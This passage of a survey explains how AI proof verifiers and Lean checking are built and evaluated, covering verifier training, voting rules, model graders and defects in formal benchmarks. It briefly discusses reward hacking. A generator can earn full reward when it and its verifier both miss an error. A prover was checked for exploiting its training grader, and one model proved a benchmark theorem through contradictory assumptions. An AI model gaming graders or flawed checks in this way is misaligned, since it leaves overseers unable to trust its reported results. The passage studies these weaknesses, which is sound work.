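When a proof fails, the generator gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success, and a higher reward still for repairing the proof. But its assessment only has to agree with the verifier's, so if both miss an error, the generator still gets the full reward.

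### Labelling harder proofs without experts

As the generator improved, it wrote flawed proofs whose errors the verifier often missed in a single reading. Such proofs are valuable for training the verifier but slow for people to label, so the team automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks m times whether the fault is real. The analysis counts if most of these checks confirm it.
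3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

As with single steps, repeated analyses catch more errors than a single analysis does. Shao and colleagues also argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Their procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. They say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

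If the verifier misses an error every time it reads a proof, the procedure labels the proof 1, and the next version learns to accept the error. The procedure can therefore train a verifier to usually catch errors that it sometimes caught before, but it cannot reveal errors that the verifier always misses.

For its hardest tests, the finished model wrote 64 proofs per problem and analysed each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120; the top human score was 90.

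These marks are good evidence that the generator improved. Other results are weaker evidence, such as a win over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, because DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring and the generator had been trained to satisfy it. Shao and colleagues do not report the verifier's TPR and TNR, so the verifier's progress is hard to separate from the generator's.

### Labels from Lean

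Another way to avoid human labelling is to take the labels from a program that does not miss the same errors as the verifier. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote each step of a proof both in words and in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. *LeanPRM* labels the steps before the first failure as correct, and the failing step and all later ones as wrong.

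Lean also rejects sound mathematics if the formal code contains a mistake. The team therefore used another model call to distinguish mathematical errors from formal ones, and dropped proofs that failed only for formal reasons. This left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

Training on this collection raised Qwen3-4B's balanced accuracy on whole Hard2Verify responses from 37.1% to 72.8%. The starting score is below chance, perhaps because the team counted unreadable answers as wrong, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. A fairer baseline is a copy trained the same way on PRM800K's human labels, which reached 63.1%. On IMO-GradingBench, the Lean-trained verifier reached 66.4%, far below Claude Fable 5.1's 85.4%. Another copy, trained only to solve problems, improved its solve rate from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not get better at verifying. Chen and colleagues found a similar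 result in two of their three small models.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues argue that such data can grow as provers improve, since stronger provers will write harder proofs for Lean to label. The weak point is sorting the errors, which still depends on a model. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 supposedly wrong steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 steps in each class to be sound. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs it reviewed that were labelled correct.

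### What each part of the training adds

Kong and colleagues added one component at a time to their verifier for university proofs, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B and tested each version on 94 expert-labelled proofs that they had kept out of training. In the first six rows, each version builds on the one above it, except that the reward for reasons replaces the reward for verdicts alone:

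| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight passes, all must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
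| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |

The additional expert-labelled proofs were difficult and mostly flawed, so they made the verifier stricter and lowered its overall score. A verifier trained mostly on flawed proofs learns to reject too often. Adding about 1,200 repaired, valid proofs corrected this and produced the largest gain.

The trained verifier beat GPT-5.5 by 8.5 points even with a single pass. Its advantage came entirely from accepting more valid proofs, since GPT-5.5 rejected slightly more of the flawed ones. Much of what it learned may therefore be how much detail these experts let a proof leave out. It had also trained on proofs of problems from the same benchmark, so it may have already seen some of the problems that the 94 proofs answer. The sample is small too. If half of the proofs are valid, a single proof changes the acceptance rate for valid proofs or the rejection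 rate for flawed ones by about two points.

Training can also improve a verifier's scores for the wrong reasons. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that training improved results on proofs but not precision on problems with a final answer. They suspect that models often reward style or procedure over valid mathematics.

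### Accepting a proof only if every pass accepts it

The eight-pass version follows a rule from *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), in which the verifier reads a proof k times and rejects it if it objects even once. The rule suits verifiers that often overlook errors but seldom invent them. On IMO-GradingBench, majority voting hardly changed the results, as was also true on Hard2Verify, but the stricter rule kept improving them as the team added passes.

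If the passes erred independently, k of them would give

- TPR after k passes = TPR^k
- TNR after k passes = 1 − (1 − TNR)^k

Kong and colleagues' verifier had a TPR of 0.814 and a TNR of 0.770 in a single pass. If passes erred independently, then with k = 8 the TPR would fall to 0.814⁸, or about 0.19, and the TNR would rise to more than 0.9999. The rule would catch almost every error but would be useless, because it would also reject about four out of five valid proofs. In fact, the TPR fell only to 0.794 and the TNR rose only to 0.850, because the passes mostly err on the same proofs.

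If the single-pass rates are typical of all eight passes, we can estimate roughly how often the passes make the same mistakes. One pass accepts 23% of the flawed proofs, and all eight accept 15%, so when one pass misses an error, the other seven also miss it about two-thirds of the time. The passes also tend to reject the same valid proofs. About 21% of valid proofs draw at least one objection, and on average roughly nine in ten passes reject them.

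Training may contribute to this agreement, since Naik and colleagues point out that it often narrows the range of a model's outputs. Another possibility is that some of the objections to "valid" proofs are right. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed proofs that human graders had passed but model verifiers had rejected. They found a critical error in 8 of the 10 proofs rejected by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and in 9 of the 20 rejected by GPT-5. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The reviewers could see the objections, which may have made them readier to agree, but the contrast between the models is large.

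Verification passes that read a proof in different ways should make fewer of the same mistakes. In the best method that Huang, Tang and colleagues tested, the verifier first reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, this method raised GPT-5 mini's TNR from about 66% to 82% and lowered its TPR from 92% to 85%.

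The team also used the method to guide Gemini 3 Pro Preview's revisions on the six problems of IMO 2025. The model scored 13 out of 42 without a verifier, 17 with 12 repeated readings of each whole proof, and 22 with the progressively finer readings, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated readings. Each score comes from one set of six proofs, so the differences could partly be luck.

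Naik and colleagues varied the prompts instead. Two of the prompts from their search for errors gave different verdicts on 51% of the proofs. Their final rule accepts a proof if at least 8 of 12 calls accept it.

### Three cheap judges

Different models might be expected to share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model. Grayzel tested this in 2026 with three inexpensive models, which marked all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench with a reference solution. The TNRs here follow from the published counts and rates:

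| Judge or rule | TPR | TNR | Acceptances that were correct | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.3% | 72.2% | 64.0% | 80.1% |
| Majority of three | 91.2% | 83.8% | 74.4% | 86.3% |
| All three must accept | 77.7% | 93.2% | 85.5% | 87.9% |

Requiring all three judges to accept a proof made acceptances more reliable, but about one in seven was still wrong. All three accepted the same flawed proof 45 times, compared with about three times expected from independent judges with the same error rates. The marking scale explains part of this overlap. Experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs 4 or 5 points, but the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that assessed such a proof as mostly right had to round its score up to a pass.

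The strongest models also tend to make mistakes on the same proofs. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test of 200 proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) each mislabelled at least one step in 20% to 28% of the proofs. All four made errors on 26 of the proofs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the Lean-based labels.

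Of the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, 600 were not used to choose the judges and rules. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would agree with the experts most often on these 600, but it tied with the majority vote at 87.3%. Both there and on ProofBench, unanimity still made acceptances more reliable but lowered the TPR. On ProofBench, 88.7% of its acceptances were correct, compared with 78.6% for the majority vote, but its TPR was 58.5% rather than 81.9%. The ranking of the single judges did not hold. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from best to worst and Gemma from worst to best.

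Whether it is better to require a unanimous or a majority verdict depends on how harmful a wrong acceptance is and how common valid proofs are. About a third of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench are valid. If only a tenth were valid and the error rates stayed the same, 56% of the proofs accepted unanimously would be valid, compared with 38% of those accepted by majority.

Running one model three times gives much of the benefit of the mixed panel. On a sample of 200 proofs, accepting a proof only when all three runs of gpt-oss-120b accepted it raised agreement with the experts from 85.1% to 88.8%, close to the mixed panel's average of 90.2%.

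### A grader as the reward for a small prover

A grader that supplies training rewards has to use little compute, because it marks every attempt. Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained *QED-Nano* (April 2026), a prover with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad problems, and gpt-oss-20b used them to mark 16 attempts per problem on a scale from 0 to 7.

The training method compares attempts at the same problem, so a grader that gives every attempt an extra point does no harm, but one that inflates only the marks of weak proofs does. The team therefore subtracted each problem's average mark before comparing a grader's marks with human ones. On 438 solutions marked by people, gpt-oss-20b's average error ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points, depending on the prompt. In a separate test that used Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the standard, gpt-oss-120b was hardly more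 accurate than gpt-oss-20b. Adding a reference solution, which ProofGrader also uses, made the marks slightly less accurate.

Before this training, the model learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The proof scores below are percentages of the available marks, as given by Gemini 3 Pro:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
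| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After training with the grader | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench. Training with the grader added about 12 points on ProofBench, whose marking schemes have the same form as those used in training. It also added 10 points on final answers, which is reassuring because a prover cannot raise that score just by writing proofs that a grader marks highly.

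Qu and colleagues looked for signs that the prover had learned to exploit its training grader, gpt-oss-20b. They used Gemini 3 Pro to grade the tests, since tricks that work only on gpt-oss-20b would not raise Gemini's marks. An experienced evaluator from the team also marked a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini's marks on most problems, though Gemini sometimes gave higher marks, and found no clear reward hacking. This comparison does not show how far gpt-oss-20b's marks had drifted from human ones.

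The largest disagreement concerned a geometry problem from IMO 2025. A version of QED-Nano that checks and revises its own work wrote a long coordinate calculation. Gemini gave it 7 points, and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof set D equal to a sum, later treated D² as equal to that sum, and skipped major steps. Qu and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar calculations.

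The evaluator's notes cover 14 problems, and at least one human mark depended on the model's. The evaluator gave one long geometry calculation 7 points and wrote that, given its complexity, they would "simply trust the LLM judge".

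## Checking proofs in Lean

Long calculations like that one are where Lean helps most, because its kernel checks every step.

### From a problem in words to a score

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces how a formal benchmark produces a score. People or models translate a problem into a formal statement, a prover writes a proof, the kernel checks it, and evaluation software counts the successes. In one example, a quantity P equals t² − 12t + 180 on day t, where t runs from 1 to 6, and the task is to find the day when P is 160. Solving the equation gives t = 2 or t = 10, and only 2 is in range.

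Here is a formal version with a complete proof:

```
theorem find_day (t : ℤ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
    t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2 := by
  obtain ⟨h1, h6⟩ := ht
  interval_cases t <;> norm_num
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It means that if t is an integer from 1 to 6, then P is 160 exactly when t is 2. The statement contains the answer, so the prover only has to show that the answer is correct.

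The last two lines are the proof, which splits the assumption about t into its two halves, then tries each value from 1 to 6 and does the arithmetic. Commands such as `norm_num`, called tactics, build a much more detailed proof out of Lean's basic rules, and the kernel checks that proof. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects the proof.

Once Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of the proof's length or author. Model graders often miss an omitted case or an unproved "obvious" step in a written proof, but a formal proof with either gap does not pass.

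This guarantee assumes that the kernel has no serious bugs. Relying on a single program is risky, as Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), so Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several other independently written checkers. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs, and several turned up in the kernel and in other checkers. Developers responded by writing more checkers, including Breitner's con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The software around the kernel can also have loopholes that let an evaluation count a problem as solved without a valid proof.

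### Errors in the formal statement

The version of the problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined mistakenly declared t as a natural number instead of an integer. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. When t is 2, t² − 12t should be 4 − 24 = −20, but in natural numbers it is 0, which makes P 180 instead of 160. The left side of the statement is then false and the right side true, so the theorem is false. No prover can prove it, even though the original problem is easy and the Lean statement compiles without errors.

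Other conventions can cause similar trouble. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of a negative number. This saves users from having to prove that each expression is defined, but it changes the meaning of any statement that doesn't exclude those cases.

Zero itself is easy to forget. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

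`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

It looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Some errors in a formal statement make the theorem too easy instead of false. One IMO problem from 1983 asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but a widely used formal version leaves out the second part. In an early version of the benchmark CombiBench, a problem about a repeating sequence of letters assumed that N was its smallest period. The Lean version assumed that no natural number below N was a period, but 0 always counts as a period because shifting a sequence by zero places changes nothing. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. A model found the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem in a few lines without any of the combinatorics, and the kernel correctly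 accepted the proof.

### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on five widely used benchmarks. Several of these exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants. For each subtraction a − b of natural numbers, for example, the checker tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that b is at most a. If it can't, it issues a warning. Other checkers search for a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions, and success proves that the statement is defective. Adding up the variants of each benchmark gives these totals:

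| Benchmark | Variants | Statements | Warnings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that these numbers are not error rates. The variants overlap, so the same miniF2F problem can appear up to seven times, and one statement can trigger several warnings. Many warnings are also harmless. When the team examined 55 from ProverBench by hand, 42 pointed to real problems. The checkers can also miss errors, because they cannot detect a missing condition if the formal statement is consistent without it.

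Of ProverBench's 208 proven defects, 199 are axioms that the checkers found in its files. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof, so a benchmark that adds its own axioms may let provers use facts that they should have to prove.

Defective statements can lower a score or raise it. The team took 20 problems with proven defects, corrected them by hand and gave both versions to two small provers. Neither could solve the unprovable originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. If 5% of a benchmark's statements are false, no prover can score above 95%, and a reader may mistake the missing points for a lack of ability. But the original ProofNet contains statements that are too weak, and pass rates fell when the team tested provers on a corrected version. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible score does not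 show that a benchmark is sound.

### Comparing the statement with the words

Lean's kernel checks the proof, so the hard judgement is whether the formal statement means the same as the problem in words. This property is called statement fidelity. No kernel can check it, so someone has to, though this usually involves far less reading than checking the proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could find mismatches between a problem and its Lean statement. They collected 92 problems, mostly from reported or corrected errors, and asked about six kinds of mismatch in each, such as a missing condition or the wrong type of number, for a total of 552 judgements. GPT-5.2, using extended reasoning, reported 91% of the real mismatches (a recall of 0.91). Its precision was only 0.24, so about three out of four reports were wrong.

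These rates, together with an overall accuracy of 54.6%, imply that there were about 80 real mismatches and that GPT-5.2 reported around 320. It cleared only about half of the cases that had no such mismatch. With written proofs, by contrast, models more often err by accepting flawed work.

The scoring explains some of the false alarms. Most of the problems had a known error, and a model that noticed it but put it under the wrong heading got no credit. The problems averaged less than one real mismatch each, so reporting every kind of mismatch in every problem would have given a precision of about 0.15. GPT-5.2's precision was only slightly higher. It was best at finding wrong definitions and missing conditions, which often show up in a direct comparison of the two texts. It was much worse at finding translation errors such as contradictory assumptions, which a reader can detect only by working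 out what the Lean code implies.

A model like this is useful as a first screen because it misses few mismatches and an expert can dismiss the false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend running the automatic checkers first, then a model, and leaving the final decision to people.

The first thing to check in a research paper's Lean code is whether it covers the main theorem. About 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, while the code proves one of its corollaries. There is a smaller difference in OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain algorithms must be. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the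 paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

### Erdős Problem 124

A formal statement can also match a written problem that is easier than its author intended. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Problem 124 in the database of Erdős's conjectures. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked someone to confirm the statement before people got carried away. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database, said the proof correctly solved a problem that Erdős had posed in at least one source.

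The problem concerns writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle's version allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1, so the available powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Brown's criterion, a known result, applies to lists that start with 1. If no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once.

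The powers of 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition. For any power x in the list, the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The total for the three bases is therefore at least (x − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1, which is just enough. The same argument works for any set of bases whose values of 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, as the problem assumes. In the harder version, the number 1 is not available, so the list starts with 3 and Brown's criterion no longer applies.

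An account quoted on Hacker News says that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, but nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalisation, but if that account is right, the Lean statement matched two of the papers and the mistake was already in Erdős's wording.

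Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. This difficulty also occurs outside Lean, and most of Aletheia's technically correct answers in ordinary language missed what Erdős had meant. A formal statement at least specifies which version the prover has proved, and readers can check it by reading a few lines.

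### How well models now prove in Lean

In 2025, formal provers were far behind models that wrote proofs in words. By late 2026, the best models could prove nearly anything in a graduate textbook in Lean. Vals AI's *ProofBench*, which is unrelated to the olympiad collection of the same name, has 100 private problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate courses, in fields such as measure theory, number theory and algebraic geometry. Lean experts wrote the formal statements, and a second review checked them. A model receives each problem in words and in Lean, and has 40 turns in which to search Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, and test its code. It can submit one proof. These are some of the results as of 29 October 2026:

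| System | Problems proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 |
| AlephProver | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | $1.71 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99% | $0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 26% | $0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16% | $0.14 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dates from February 2026, so the best score on these problems rose sharply within the year. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between the leading systems. A system that proves 97% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of proving all 100 in a sample.

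The perfect scores also show that none of the 100 formal statements is false in the way the day problem was, because a false statement has no proof. A formal statement could still be weaker than the original problem in words, and the scores rely on the experts' review to rule that out.

Low scores on this test do not always mean poor mathematics. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submits are correct, but it usually runs out of turns before submitting one. AlephProver, a specialised system from the company Logical Intelligence, proved 99 problems when it could spend up to $75 on each. It proved the last one for $113 after Vals AI raised the limit.

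Harder tests use unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) started with 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that formalising a major new result is almost a separate project from finding it. A model could therefore solve one of these problems in words and still fail the test.

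Models can now also formalise very long proofs that were already known. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The theorem was the last remaining item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems for proof assistants. The code ran to 13 million lines. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling it, but he succeeded on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

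Mathematicians can also use Lean to check ordinary research. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

### Why AI-written proofs now come with Lean versions

VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026, shows why the Lean version matters. The theorem compares two functions of a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, they still differ only in their signs. Written out in full, each has n! terms for an n-by-n matrix, or more than two quintillion when n is 20.

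A computation that uses only addition and multiplication can find the determinant of an n × n matrix in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. The question was whether the same is true of the permanent. VP is the class of polynomials that can be computed this efficiently, and the permanent belongs to VNP, which contains VP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, over the real numbers, the two classes are equal exactly when the permanent is in VP.

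Anthropic's paper proves that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for large n, where c is a positive constant. This bound grows faster than any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k log n), with the logarithm to base 2, and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker, but it also grows faster than any fixed power of n.

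The two proofs appeared less than four hours apart. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's 70-page paper listed Claude as its only author and came with 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's came with 440,000. No human mathematician had yet checked the arguments. Without a Lean version, experts would have had to search 70 unfamiliar pages for mistakes before anyone could rely on the result, and model graders still miss many errors in research-level proofs. Aaronson writes that Lean versions are standard for such announcements and certify correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

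Someone still has to compare the Lean theorem and its definitions, including the definition of a computation, with those in the paper. In VP, a computation can reuse its intermediate results any number of times. If the Lean definition did not allow this, the theorem would cover only a restricted kind of computation and would be weaker than VP ≠ VNP, but the kernel would accept it anyway.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how such a comparison can work. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of AI-written Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly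 that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Other theorems take much more work to compare, because Mathlib does not yet contain the definitions they need. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked all of them as of November. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, because many possible mistakes would have made it false. But the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.
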